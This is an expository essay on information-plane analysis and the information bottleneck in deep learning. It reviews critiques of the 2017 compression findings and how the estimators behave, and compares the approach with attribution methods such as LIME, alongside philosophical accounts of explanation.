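For the 4,096 equally likely patterns of the 2017 experiment, H(T) depends only on which patterns share exactly the same activations, and normally none do. A tanh neuron in the first hidden layer adds up the weights of the input values that are on. Unless the weights happen to be related in a special way, no two patterns give exactly the same sum, and tanh turns different sums into different outputs. One neuron is therefore enough to identify the pattern, and the same argument applies to the later layers. Hence

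I(X;T) = log₂ 4096 = 12 bits

before training, after it and at every epoch in between. Each layer also keeps all of the roughly 0.99 bits that the pattern carries about the label. In a plane with exact values, every layer would sit at the point (12, 0.99) for all 10,000 epochs. Computers do round activations, typically to about seven significant digits, so a heavily saturated neuron can store the same value for two patterns. But this rounding is far finer than the 30 bins of the 2017 experiment.

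If 10,000 test photographs all produce different activations, I(X;T) is log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits, whatever the network has learned.

With continuous inputs, the exact value of I(X;T) is usually infinite. Suppose that the input can be any number between 0 and 1. The exact output of a tanh neuron determines every binary digit of this number. Each digit adds one bit of information, and there is no last digit. Amjad and Geiger (2018) proved in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* that I(X;T) is infinite for almost every choice of weights if the activation function is tanh, a sigmoid or leaky ReLU, which has a small slope for negative inputs where ReLU is flat. With ReLU, the information can be finite because ReLU maps a whole range of inputs to zero, but it is infinite if even a single neuron is active over some range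 of continuous inputs.

Amjad and Geiger asked whether a network could be trained by minimizing the bottleneck objective, I(X;T) − β · I(T;Y). With continuous inputs, the objective is infinite for almost all weights, so it can't be used to choose between networks. With a finite set of inputs, it changes only when two inputs start or stop sharing the same activations. Its gradient is zero everywhere else, so gradient descent has no direction in which to adjust the weights. Other researchers had reported training good classifiers with this objective. Amjad and Geiger attribute those successes to the changes the researchers made to get it to work, such as adding noise or replacing the information terms with computable bounds.

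The objective would have another weakness even if it were finite and smooth, because mutual information does not depend on how the activations are arranged. Suppose one neuron outputs 0 and 0.1 for the two images labelled "dark" in the two-pixel task, and 0.9 and 1 for the two labelled "bright". Another neuron outputs 0 and 0.9 for the dark images and 0.1 and 1 for the bright ones. Both carry 2 bits about the image and 1 bit about the label. But the next layer can recover the label from the first neuron with a single threshold at 0.5, while the second requires three thresholds. Amjad and Geiger use similar examples to show that the objective rewards neither simple decision rules nor robustness to noise.

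### Labels that contain no randomness

Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, found a separate problem, which concerns the bottleneck bound and would remain even with perfect estimates. In many classification tasks, each input has exactly one correct label. A summary can then carry at most as much information about the label as it carries about the input, and never more than H(Y), so the bound is

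largest possible I(T;Y) = min( I(X;T), H(Y) )

The curve is a straight slope followed by a flat line. As in the two-pixel task, the best summary keeps only the label when β is above 1, which puts it at the corner where the two lines meet, and keeps nothing when β is below 1. Varying β therefore does not trace out the curve, although it does when labels are partly random.

A summary on the bound is also not necessarily useful. A summary that gives the label half of the time and a blank otherwise lies exactly on the bound. In the two-pixel task, it carries half a bit about the input and half a bit about the label, but it has not grouped similar images or discarded any particular detail.

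Kolchinsky and colleagues demonstrated this on handwritten digits, using a hidden layer with two noisy neurons. With the usual objective, they found only three solutions near the bound: no compression, one cluster of activations for each digit, and a single cluster for all digits. When they squared I(X;T) in the objective, they also found solutions in between, such as one with separate clusters for the ones, the sevens, and all the other digits. Other runs grouped the digits differently, and the objective did not favour grouping them by visual similarity.

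Deterministic labels also rule out a trade-off between layers when a network labels every training example correctly. Its last hidden layer must carry all the information about those labels, and by the data-processing inequality, so must every earlier layer. Later layers can discard more information about the input, but they cannot give up label information in return. The 2017 paper reported such a trade-off in a task with slightly random labels. Kolchinsky and colleagues show that when labels are nearly deterministic, as they were in that task, an accurate network can make only a small trade-off.

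### What the bins respond to

If exact information does not fall in a deterministic network, something else must explain the curves that do. In his review, Geiger argues that they mostly show geometry, meaning how far apart the activations for different inputs are. He uses an example with 512 inputs in four equally common classes. The exact information is always 9 bits about the input and 2 bits about the label, but the binned estimates depend on the size of the bins relative to the gaps between activations:

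| Where the activations fall | Estimate of I(X;T) | Estimate of I(T;Y) |
|---|---|---|
| All in one bin | 0 | 0 |
| Each class in a bin of its own | 2 | 2 |
| Each input in a bin of its own | 9 | 2 |

A network can produce both phases by changing where its activations fall, as the saturating tanh neuron did. Both estimates rise as training spreads the activations over more bins. If the activations for each class then gather into a tight cluster, the estimate of I(X;T) falls while the estimate of I(T;Y) stays high. Activations can also end up sharing bins because all the activations in the layer shrink. Halving every activation has the same effect as doubling the bin width.

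Other common estimators also depend on distance. Kernel density estimation treats each activation as a small cloud instead of a point, so two inputs become harder to tell apart as their clouds overlap. The cloud's width plays the same role as a bin's width. Geiger concludes that results from different estimators are not directly comparable. A researcher who reports compression and one who reports none may both be right about what they measured.

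Some published estimates violate the data-processing inequality, under which the exact information a layer carries about the input cannot exceed that of the layer before it. In one network with hidden layers of 12, 3, 2, 12, 2 and 2 neurons, the estimate for the fourth layer was higher than for the third throughout training. The fourth layer had more neurons, so its activations could occupy more combinations of bins. Layer width may also partly explain why deeper layers carried less information in the 2017 chart, since those layers were also narrower. Three fully saturated neurons can occupy only 8 combinations of outer bins, which is at most 3 bits, whereas ten can occupy 1,024, or at most 10 bits.

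Estimates of label information can be wrong too. Geiger describes a digit classifier that was 96.9% accurate but whose last layer had an estimated I(T;Y) of about 1. Fano's inequality, which relates errors to information, implies that a classifier that accurate on ten equally common digits must carry at least about 3 bits about the label.

These criticisms also affect how to read the more recent OLMo 2 results. Conklin and colleagues recorded only the approximate direction of the activations, so the decline they found means that this direction contained less information about the current token. The exact activations may have contained as much as before.

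### Adding noise to the network

One remedy is to change the network so that nearby activations really are hard to tell apart. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, added random noise to every activation:

T = f(X) + Z

Here f(X) is the layer's usual output and Z is normally distributed noise of a fixed size. The noise is present during training, and the next layer receives the noisy values. I(X;T) is then finite and depends on the weights.

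The tanh neuron from the previous section, with its four equally likely inputs, shows the difference. With a weight of 0.3, its outputs are at least 0.43 apart. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 rarely causes one to be mistaken for another, so the neuron carries nearly 2 bits. With a weight of 2, the two positive outputs are only 0.04 apart, as are the two negative ones. The noise hides these gaps, and the information drops to about 1 bit. This loss is real because the next layer cannot reliably tell those outputs apart either.

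Goldfeld and colleagues did find compression in such networks, and traced it to inputs of the same class moving closer together. They also found that binned estimates in ordinary networks track the same clustering, so the 2017 experiment had measured clustering rather than a loss of information. According to Geiger, the information in a noisy version of the 2017 network rose and fell several times during training, rather than falling in one long phase. A penalty that kept the weight vectors at right angles to each other and of equal length prevented compression, and one network in the study classified very well without clustering its activations.

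These results apply to ordinary networks to the extent that the noisy networks resemble them. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* reports experiments in which noisy networks were a reasonable substitute for ordinary ones. However, researchers still have to choose the amount of noise, and the measured information can rise simply because a network's activations grow relative to that noise.

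Dropout, which many networks already use to reduce overfitting, is another source of randomness. In its usual form, it sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training. This does not solve the problem, because the remaining activations keep their exact values. Suppose a layer consists of one neuron that gives each of the 4,096 patterns a different nonzero output, and dropout removes the output half of the time. Then I(X;T) is 6 bits, whichever weights produce those outputs. With continuous inputs, I(X;T) is still infinite.

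Gaussian dropout instead multiplies each activation by a random number close to 1, which blurs nearby values together. Butakov and colleagues use it to keep the mutual information finite, citing *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (Adilova, Geiger and Fischer, 2023). One advantage over adding a fixed amount of noise is that doubling every activation in a layer also doubles the blur, so the information stays the same.

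### Adapting the estimator

Other researchers kept ordinary networks and tried to improve the estimates. In *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, Chelombiev and colleagues (2019) chose new bins for each layer at each epoch, so that every bin contained the same number of activation values. This prevents a change of scale from looking like a change in information, but it can also hide saturation: if a layer has one neuron with four possible outputs, four such bins always separate all the outputs, even if two of them are 0.96 and 1.00.

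Their results varied with the random starting weights. Geiger reports that the estimate of I(X;T) could rise and then fall, fall and then rise, only rise, or not change at all. ReLU networks did not compress on average, though some individual ones did. They did compress when trained with weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. Geiger suggests that weight decay makes many ReLU neurons inactive, which would have a similar effect to saturation.

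Noshad and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable Mutual Information Estimation using Dependence Graphs*, sorted activations into bins and used a hash function to assign the bins at random to a smaller set of codes. With this method, they found compression in both tanh and ReLU networks trained on handwritten digits. But nearby activations still get the same code, so clustering could explain this result too.

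In *Information Plane Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Matrix-Based Renyi's Entropy*, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2019) applied a different measure to large image networks, an entropy-like quantity calculated from the similarities between pairs of activations. They saw compression mostly on the training data, especially for harder datasets, and suggest that it may be linked to overfitting. Many researchers stop training once results on held-out data stop improving, and Wickstrøm and colleagues found that a strict version of this rule ended training before the compression phase began. This casts some doubt on the claim that compression explains generalization, although a measure based on similarity does not test that claim directly.

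### Estimating from summaries of the data

Mutual information is also harder to estimate in large networks, because the number of samples needed for a reliable estimate grows exponentially with the number of neurons in the layer. Butakov and colleagues tried to avoid this by using a second network to reduce each image of a digit to four numbers. They also reduced each layer's activations to four numbers, then estimated the mutual information between the two summaries. Their best estimator performed well on artificial images for which they knew the true mutual information.

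The summaries can discard the information that matters. Suppose an activation has one component that varies a lot but is pure noise and another that varies little but identifies the input. A method that keeps only the component that varies most will keep the noise, and the estimate will be zero. Butakov and colleagues prove that the loss of information can be arbitrarily large in such cases. They also cite an estimate that images of handwritten digits vary in about 12 or 13 independent ways, so a summary of four numbers keeps only their main features.

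Butakov and colleagues added Gaussian dropout to their digit classifier to make the mutual information finite. The classifier's first compression phase came when the loss began to fall faster, whereas the 2017 paper had placed compression after most of the fitting. None of the compression phases was large, and Butakov and colleagues leave open whether the original hypothesis holds.

### Counting in networks with on/off neurons

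If a network's neurons output only 0 or 1, each layer has a limited number of possible states, so I(X;T) is finite without added noise or bins. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) used such networks in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, but warn that finite information can still be hard to estimate. A layer with D binary neurons has 2ᴰ possible states, and if there are many more states than inputs, nearly every input gets its own state. The estimate then approaches log₂ of the number of inputs and reveals little about the layer. In a test with 1,000 samples of random bits, the estimates were too low beyond about seven bits and levelled off at about 10, even as the true number kept rising. They therefore consider 10,000 test images enough for layers of up to ten neurons.

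They apply this standard to earlier work, including the networks with rounded activations that Lorenzen and colleagues studied. A layer with eight neurons and 8-bit activations has 2⁶⁴ possible states, and they calculate that a reliable estimate would take about 10³⁵ samples. This is a serious objection to results on handwritten digits, where researchers have only a sample of the possible images. It does not apply when researchers run all 4,096 patterns of the 2017 task, because they can then calculate the mutual information exactly.

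Nothnagel and Geiger trained 375 networks on four datasets. They measured only the layers narrow enough for their method, except for two wider layers on the 2017 task. For each layer, they compared the highest value of I(X;T) during training with its average over the last 50 epochs. In a large majority of cases, the average was at least 25% below the peak. In one network trained on digits, I(X;T) ended slightly above log₂ 10 (about 3.3 bits), which suggests that the layer had mostly settled into ten patterns, one for each digit.

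This is good evidence that layers can lose information about their inputs during training, since binning or added noise cannot cause a fall in these networks. It is weaker evidence for two phases. In the networks whose paths Nothnagel and Geiger plot, I(X;T) was highest at the first epoch, so there was no initial rise. They suggest that random starting weights produce many different patterns in on/off neurons, whereas in ordinary networks they produce small activations that share a few bins. Binning may therefore partly explain the initial rise in the 2017 chart. Their measure also counts a layer as compressed if its information falls early and then rises again, as long as it ends below its peak.

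The link between compression and generalization was inconsistent. Nothnagel and Geiger calculated the rank correlation between a layer's final information about the input and the network's accuracy on held-out data. If compression helped, the correlation should have been negative. It ranged from −0.76 for one design trained on handwritten digits to +0.86 for another trained on pictures of clothing. On the 2017 task, it was about +0.5 in the two layers narrow enough to measure reliably, so networks that kept more information about the input tended to be more accurate.

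A layer can lose information by discarding irrelevant details or by becoming useless for the task. Weight decay, which the researchers varied, can push a network towards either outcome. The correlations therefore do not show that compression itself helped or harmed any of these networks.

| Study | Network | Quantity measured | Did it fall during training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfeld and colleagues | tanh networks with noise added to the activations | Information in the noisy activations | Yes, sometimes more than once |
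| Chelombiev and colleagues | tanh and ReLU networks on the 2017 task | Estimates that adapt to the activations | In some runs |
| Noshad and colleagues | tanh and ReLU networks on digits | Information after binning and hashing | Yes |
| Wickstrøm and colleagues | Small and large image classifiers | Similarity-based version of entropy | Yes, mostly on training data |
| Lorenzen and colleagues | Networks with rounded activations | Information in the rounded activations | In the last hidden layer of tanh networks on the 2017 task; slightly in ReLU networks on digits |
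| Butakov and colleagues | Convolutional digit classifier with Gaussian dropout | Information between four-number summaries | In several short phases |
| Nothnagel and Geiger | 375 networks with on/off neurons | Information in narrow layers | Usually, often from the first epoch |

### What the plots are still good for

Geiger does not conclude that researchers should give up the information plane. It reduces the geometry of a whole layer to two numbers per epoch, which can show effects of training methods that test accuracy does not. For example, overfitting can appear as a late fall in the estimate of I(T;Y) on held-out data. But users need to know which estimator produced the plot and whether that estimator responds to clustering, shrinking or both.

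Geiger rejects the idea that a good network has to discard everything irrelevant about its input. Convolutional layers, and wide layers generally, often keep nearly every input in a dataset distinct throughout training. Goldfeld and colleagues found this in one convolutional network even with only two bins per neuron. Such networks can still classify new images very well, and so can networks designed to be exactly invertible. Geiger also found the evidence against a causal link between compression in the information plane and generalization more convincing than the evidence for it.

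*Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) now includes this geometric reading, explaining that binned estimates in deterministic networks can track clustering instead of a loss of information. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) still describes the evidence for a compression phase as inconsistent, and says that this undermines the bottleneck as a causal explanation of generalization. Estimating mutual information in wide networks also remains difficult. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that an estimator designed for convolutional networks did not work at the widths of standard designs such as VGG and ResNet.

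### A bottleneck based on synergy

*A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) proposes changing the objective itself. It is based on synergy, the extra predictive power that inputs have together and not separately. The paper measures this with interaction information, which for two inputs is

I(X₁,X₂;Y) − I(X₁;Y) − I(X₂;Y)

Here are its values for four simple tasks with two on/off inputs. In the first three, all four combinations of inputs are equally likely:

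| Label | First input alone | Second input alone | Both together | Interaction information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first input | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| The shared value of two inputs that always match | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The ordinary bottleneck does not distinguish the first two tasks, because the best summary in each carries one bit about the input and one bit about the label. Interaction information distinguishes a label that can be read from one input from a label that requires both. The last row shows that interaction information can also be negative, when the inputs carry the same information.

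The new objective might describe learning better than the old one, but a fall in a synergy-based quantity would not confirm the 2017 claim, which was about I(X;T). Interaction information is made up of mutual information terms, so measuring it inside a large network still requires choosing an estimator.

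## What the information plane represents, compared with feature attribution

Each point in an information plane represents, by convention, one layer at one stage of training. It still represents that layer even if its coordinates are wrong. The meaning of the coordinates is less clear, because an axis labelled I(X;T) can show different quantities depending on the method used to produce it.

### What a point stands for

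Suppose that a chart of the 2017 experiment places a layer at 6 bits of information about the input. There are at least three ways to read this:

| Reading | Is it correct? |
|---|---|
| The exact activations leave 6 of the 12 bits of uncertainty about the pattern | No, because they normally identify the pattern completely |
| The bin numbers leave 6 bits of uncertainty about the pattern | Yes, because Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby ran every pattern through the network and counted |
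| The next layer makes no use of differences smaller than a bin | Perhaps, but someone has to test it |

In DEKI terms, these are three keys to the same chart. The axis label suggests the first key, which leads to a false conclusion about almost any ordinary network. Under the second key, the chart accurately represents how a layer groups inputs at one level of detail. The third key, for a network with noise in its activations, has to specify the amount of noise, because changing that amount would change the layer's position on the chart.

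A path in the plane can also represent the average of several networks. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby averaged the paths of 50 networks, which were similar enough that the average represented each one fairly. In later experiments with adaptive bins, some networks compressed and others did not. An average over those networks would still describe the group, but it might not match the path of any single network.

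In *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig (2025) list five features of scientific representations, such as standing for a target and supporting conclusions about it, and invite readers to check that the information plane has them. It does, but a plane plotted from bad measurements would have them too. The list helps to show that the plane represents a network, while the entitlements of Khalifa, Millson and Risjord are more useful for deciding which conclusions to draw from it.

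### Which conclusions the chart supports

In the two-pixel network, the first hidden layer has the activations (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1), (4, 0, 0) and (5, 0, 0) for the images (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Suppose an analyst sorts these activations into bins of width 2, starting at zero. The two images with a dark left pixel then share one list of bin numbers, and the two with a bright left pixel share another. The layer's estimated mutual information is therefore 1 bit with the image and 1 bit with the label. The analyst concludes that the layer has discarded the right pixel.

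She has read the coordinates correctly, so she is entitled to derivation. For characterization, she has to say that the coordinates describe bin numbers. Her question also has to be about the layer's behaviour over the whole set of images, because the coordinates are averages and would not be relevant to a question about a single image.

Her conclusion fails because of how the information is measured. If she doubles the weights going into the layer and halves the weights going out of it, the network gives exactly the same scores as before, but the layer's activations become (0, 0, 0), (2, 0, 2), (8, 0, 0) and (10, 0, 0). These all have different lists of bin numbers, so the layer's measured information about the image is now 2 bits. The layer appeared to have discarded the right pixel in the first chart, but appears to have kept it in the second.

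She can test a weaker conclusion by rounding each activation in the original network down to the bottom of its bin and running the later layers on the result. The score for "dark" on the image (0, 1) falls from 9 to 1, but all four images keep their labels. She can conclude that the network does not need the differences within a bin to label these images. She got the idea from the chart, but her evidence for it is the extra run. For a large network, she would have to repeat the run on many inputs and check how often the label changed.

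An analyst cannot predict that a network will do well on new inputs just from seeing a layer compress, because some networks compress without generalizing well. Other networks generalize well without compressing.

She may be able to predict the generalization gap of a network from a familiar family. Kawaguchi and colleagues found that compression correlates with small generalization gaps. This gives her some reason to expect a small gap in another image classifier that compresses, if it is of the same kind and she estimates the information in the same way.

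### What the coordinates leave out

A layer's coordinates in the information plane do not show which inputs it fails to distinguish or which features it keeps. In the training photographs of huskies and wolves, all the wolves and none of the huskies had snow behind them. If half of the photographs showed wolves, a layer that recorded only the presence of snow would carry 1 bit about the photograph and 1 bit about the label. A layer that recorded only the species would carry the same amounts, so the two layers would occupy the same point. But a network that relied on the first layer would classify a husky in snow as a wolf.

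The omission matters because the information plane is supposed to help explain generalization, and one layer generalizes better than the other. LIME can help reveal this difference, as it did when its explanations drew students' attention to the snow. An analyst could also replot the layers using photographs of huskies in snow and wolves on grass, where snow no longer indicates a wolf. The snow layer would then lose its information about the label, but the analyst would already have to suspect the snow to choose those photographs.

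The plane also leaves out the weights, so a neuron that has merely memorized its training set can look like an extreme case of successful compression on the horizontal axis.

These omissions do no harm for other questions, such as whether weight decay makes a layer's activations cluster more tightly, which a researcher can answer without knowing which photographs are in which cluster. But the chart omits what a researcher would need to explain why the network mislabelled one photograph out of 10,000, since correcting that mistake would hardly move any of the points.

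### Salmon's partitions and the information bottleneck

The theory behind the information plane might still explain something even if the charts are hard to interpret. In *Understanding Deep Learning With Statistical Relevance*, Räz defends this possibility using Wesley Salmon's account of explanation. For Salmon, explaining why something has a property means finding the factors that change the probability of that property. One sorts cases into groups, using only divisions that change the probability, until no further division of any group would change it.

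In Salmon's example, a man takes birth-control pills and does not become pregnant. The pills do not explain this, because men who don't take them have the same probability of pregnancy, zero. A good explanation divides people into men and women and then divides only the women by whether they take the pill.

A group is homogeneous if no further division would change the probability within it. The four equally likely images of the two-pixel task show how the two requirements work together:

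| How to group the images | Probability of "bright" in each group | Are the groups homogeneous? | Are there needless divisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All together | ½ | No | No |
| By the right pixel | ½, ½ | No | Yes |
| By the left pixel | 0, 1 | Yes | No |
| Each image separately | 0, 0, 1, 1 | Yes | Yes |

Only grouping by the left pixel meets both requirements. In this task it is the same as grouping by label. It keeps the 1 bit of information about the label and drops 1 of the 2 bits about the image.

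A minimal sufficient statistic has the same two virtues, because it keeps everything relevant and as little else as possible. Räz proves that Salmon's homogeneous partitions and minimal sufficient statistics are equivalent. If T(x) is the group that contains input x, both satisfy the condition

T(x) = T(x′) if and only if p(y|x) = p(y|x′) for every label y

Read from left to right, the condition means that inputs in the same group have the same label probabilities, so the groups are homogeneous and T is sufficient. Read from right to left, it means that inputs with the same label probabilities are in the same group, so there are no needless divisions and T is minimal.

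The information bottleneck relaxes this condition. In the earlier version of the task with partly random labels, no two images have the same probability of "bright", so each image forms its own group under Salmon's requirements. But grouping by the left pixel scores better on the bottleneck objective unless label information has a very high weight, because the right pixel reveals so little about the label. Räz connects this to deep learning by claiming that networks implicitly solve the relaxed problem as they train.

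That claim is doubtful if ordinary networks do not compress, but the equivalence is a mathematical result that no experiment can refute, and the partition still describes the task. In the 2017 task, 64 or fewer groups can preserve all the information that the 4,096 patterns contain about the label. A layer that gives each pattern its own activations has 4,096 groups. These groups are homogeneous, but most of the divisions between them are unnecessary, so the layer fails one of Salmon's requirements.

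Any accurate classifier's final output groups inputs by label, however the classifier works, so Räz's explanation would be more informative if it also applied inside the network. Nothnagel and Geiger found some evidence that it does in networks with on/off neurons, where one layer seemed to have mostly settled into ten patterns for the ten digits. In ordinary networks, the activations for a class may move close together without becoming equal. To apply Salmon's account to these networks, we have to decide how close two activations must be to count as the same, which brings back the problem of choosing bins.

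Even if a layer matched the partition perfectly, that would not explain why the network learned it. Räz calls this kind of explanation sub-causal because it relies on statistical relations rather than causes. Salmon later developed an account based on causes and mechanisms, but his earlier one seems most useful here as a standard for what an ideal summary would keep. Whether training produces such a summary, and whether that is why networks generalize, are separate questions.

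### Explaining the network or explaining the world

Boge and Mosig distinguish two views of explainable AI. On the narrow view, it explains the model itself. On the broad view, it can also explain why the model succeeds, by pointing to patterns in the data and to the processes in the world that produced them.

Boge and Mosig place LIME in both the narrow and the broad category. A user may want to know why a network made certain predictions, which calls for a narrow explanation, one about the network itself. A scientist who already trusts the network as an instrument may use LIME more broadly, to find out which features of the data are worth investigating. Boge and Mosig place the information bottleneck only in the narrow category, because it does not show what a network finds in its data. Their example of a purely broad method is data planing. Physicists removed the information about a physical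 quantity from the data, and the network's performance collapsed. This showed that the network had been using that quantity, but not how.

This classification fits the information plane of 2017, which does not identify the information a layer keeps. Boge and Mosig also write that the bottleneck framework can explain how models learn to generalize, but the evidence does not support such a definite claim. Räz (2024) is more cautious in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, where he describes several promising approaches to explaining why deep networks generalize, but no satisfactory answer.

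Räz suggests classifying explanations by what they explain and by what they use to explain it. A saliency map uses a trained model to explain a single output. The information bottleneck uses the model and the training procedure to explain the whole function from inputs to outputs. The information plane also needs a set of inputs, so a different set of photographs would produce a different chart for the same network and training history.

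The information plane explains only networks, but this is not a defect. Boge argues that the ultimate aim of explaining a model depends on the context. In medicine it may be to save lives, and in a dispute over a job application it may be to determine who is responsible. In most sciences, he thinks, it is to understand the phenomenon that the model makes predictions about. He makes an exception for the science of machine learning, where the network is the phenomenon.

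Räz also points out that a better theory of generalization could help scientists who use networks in other fields. It might reveal when networks tend to rely on spurious features, such as the snow behind the wolves, and therefore when scientists can treat a feature that a network relies on as a clue about the world.

### Putting explanations to the test

Boge and Mosig want explanations based on these methods to make predictions that could turn out to be wrong. They compare untested explanations to just-so stories in evolutionary biology, where an imaginative person can think up a function for any trait.

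Their best example comes from pharmacology. Feldmann and colleagues trained models to distinguish compounds that act on two biological targets from compounds that act on one. Shapley values highlighted the atoms of a caffeine structure in some of the dual-target compounds. The models also misclassified almost all of the few single-target compounds that contained this structure. This suggested that the models relied on the caffeine structure to predict two targets, and that the structure might cause a compound to act on both. The researchers then searched the literature and found an earlier study in which a different group of caffeine derivatives acted on both targets.

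Boge and Mosig think this left only one reasonable explanation, that caffeine really is connected to the effect. That conclusion is too strong, because a search for supporting studies can miss compounds that nobody reported, and the misclassified compounds show that caffeine is not always enough. Boge and Mosig also suggest the better test of comparing a large, varied group of compounds that contain caffeine with a group that do not.

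A good test favours one explanation over its rivals. Boge and Mosig use a measure of how well a hypothesis h explains a piece of evidence e:

power = [ P(h|e) − P(h|not e) ] / [ P(h|e) + P(h|not e) ]

It ranges from −1, when h would perfectly explain the absence of e, to 1, when h perfectly explains e. All the probabilities take earlier evidence into account.

The dispute over what causes compression is an example. Suppose that the only candidates are gradient noise and saturation, each with a probability of 50%. The evidence is that a tanh network compresses even when each training step uses the whole training set, which removes the noise. Suppose this evidence has a probability of 5% if noise is the cause and 95% if saturation is. Observing compression would then raise the probability of saturation to 95%, and observing none would lower it to 5%. The explanatory power of saturation is therefore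 (0.95 − 0.05) / (0.95 + 0.05) = 0.9, and that of noise is −0.9. These probabilities are invented, but Saxe and colleagues ran this experiment, and the tanh networks did compress.

The 2017 claims about the information plane were testable, though several failed the tests. A single photograph marked to show which features influenced the network usually implies no prediction until someone adds one, for instance that the label will change if grass replaces the snow.

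The table compares the standard image version of LIME with the information plane for an ordinary network:

| | LIME | Information plane |
|---|---|---|
| Target | One output of a trained network | The layers of a network over the course of training |
| Scope | Altered copies of one image | Averages over a whole set of inputs |
| Measurement | Depends on the patches, their replacement colour, the kernel width and the number of copies | Depends on the bins or other estimator, and on having enough inputs for the width of the layer |
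| Permissible inference | How the output tends to change over those copies when a patch disappears | How far a layer groups inputs together at a stated level of detail |
| Inference that needs other evidence | The network ignores a patch with a score of zero | The layer has lost information, or the network generalizes because it compresses |

### Scoring parts of an image in bits

Information theory can also explain a single prediction. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, add noise to one layer of a trained image network and find out how much of the layer they can blot out while the network still recognizes the image. They mix each activation r with random noise ε:

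z = λr + (1 − λ)ε

The noise has the mean and variance that this activation usually has across images. If λ is 1, the activation passes through unchanged. If λ is 0, only noise reaches the next layer. The network's own weights stay fixed, and the method adjusts the λ values for the image in question to minimize

classification loss + β × information let through

In the original information bottleneck, β multiplies the reward for label information, but here it multiplies the penalty, so a larger β lets less information through. The standard version takes ten steps with ten noisy copies of the image at each, so it runs the network on 100 inputs.

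Schulz and colleagues measure the information by comparing the distribution of z with the distribution it would have if it were all noise. For an activation one standard deviation above its mean, the score is 0 bits when λ is 0, about 0.64 bits when λ is 0.5, and about 3.2 bits when λ is 0.9. The score grows without limit as λ approaches 1, for the same reason that exact mutual information is usually infinite for continuous inputs. The method adds up the scores at each position in the layer and stretches the result to the image's size. In one photograph, monkeys' faces scored up to 3 bits per pixel, while a tree scored close to zero.

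A score of exactly zero has a clearer meaning here than in LIME. It means that noise has completely replaced that part of the layer. If the network still gives the right label, it did not need that part. But as Schulz and colleagues acknowledge, this does not show that the network ignores the part when there is no noise. If a photograph contains two monkeys, for example, the method may blot out one because the other is enough.

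The guarantee also applies to positions in a layer, where each neuron responds to a patch of the image rather than a single pixel. So neighbouring neurons may still pass on information about a part of the image that has a score of zero.

Schulz and colleagues say that a score in bits allows comparisons between images and between models, but this is only true if the settings are comparable, since a larger β lowers the scores and the choice of layer also affects them. The scores are upper limits, because the calculation treats the activations in a layer as independent when they usually are not. They also include any information about the layer's activations that gets through the bottleneck, whether or not it is relevant to the label.

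The method did well in tests against ten other ways of scoring images, which did not include LIME. One test used 11,849 photographs with a box drawn around the main object, and took as many of the highest-scoring pixels as the box contained. On one of the two networks, 62% of these pixels were inside the box, compared with 47% for the best alternative. However, this test measures how well a method finds the object. A correct explanation of the husky and wolf classifier would score badly, because the snow is mostly outside the box.

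In another test, Schulz and colleagues replaced parts of the image in order of importance score, once from highest to lowest and once from lowest to highest, and measured how quickly the network's performance fell. Their method had the best result on one network and, in the less favourable case, came within 0.004 of the best on the other. The comparison is slightly unfair, because they tuned their own method's settings for this measure but used the recommended settings for the other methods. The maps did change when they randomized the network's weights.

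### A separate bottleneck for each input

An ordinary bottleneck compresses the whole input at once, so its two coordinates do not reveal where the information came from. The distributed information bottleneck compresses each part of the input separately, before the parts can interact. Murphy and Bassett (2022), in *The Distributed Information Bottleneck reveals the explanatory structure of complex systems*, train a network to minimize

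β · Σ I(Uᵢ;Xᵢ) − I(U;Y)

Here Xᵢ is one part of the input, Uᵢ is a compressed and noisy version of Xᵢ, and U is all the Uᵢ together. The rest of the network receives only U and can combine the Uᵢ in any way.

Suppose each part is either kept whole or dropped. In the two-pixel task, keeping only the left pixel gives β − 1 and keeping both gives 2β − 1, so keeping only the left pixel is best when β is below 1. If the label is exclusive-or, one pixel alone carries no information about it. Keeping both pixels still gives 2β − 1, which is better than keeping neither if β is below ½. The method then assigns one bit to each pixel, whereas LIME with equal weights gives both a score of zero.

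Murphy and Bassett tried the method on a logic circuit with ten on/off inputs and one output. They started with almost no penalty and gradually increased β, which made the network drop more and more inputs. The last input left was the one that passes through the fewest gates on its way to the output. To check the results, they calculated how much information each of the 1,023 possible combinations of inputs gives about the output. At each stage, the remaining inputs were the most informative combination of their size.

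As with LIME's patches, the explanation depends on how one divides the input. Murphy and Bassett also trained networks to predict the colour at each position in the *Mona Lisa*. When they described a position by its horizontal and vertical coordinates, the networks dropped the vertical coordinate last, so height in the picture reveals more about the colour. Using distances from four points instead produced a different series of approximations to the painting.

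*Interpretability with Full Complexity by Constraining Feature Information* (Murphy and Bassett, 2022) applies the method to tabular data and plots the results in a "distributed information plane". The horizontal axis is the total information from all the features, and the vertical axis is the information about the label. In practice, the paper often plots an upper bound in place of the total and prediction error in place of the information about the label. The path in this plane shows how well the network can predict as it receives less information. The information falls because the researchers increase the penalty, so this is not evidence that ordinary training has a compression phase.

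Researchers can also see which differences within a feature the network keeps, which a single coordinate in bits does not show. With 1 bit about a feature that has four equally common values, the network can separate two values from the other two or make several pairs partly distinguishable. On a dataset of bicycle rentals, the network had learned to separate weekends from weekdays and distinguished less sharply between other days.

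Interactions between features mattered in this dataset. Models that add up a separate effect for each feature had a typical error of about 100, compared with about 50 for a model that allows pairs of features to interact. The distributed bottleneck does not restrict interactions, so it can score each feature without assuming that the features' effects add up.

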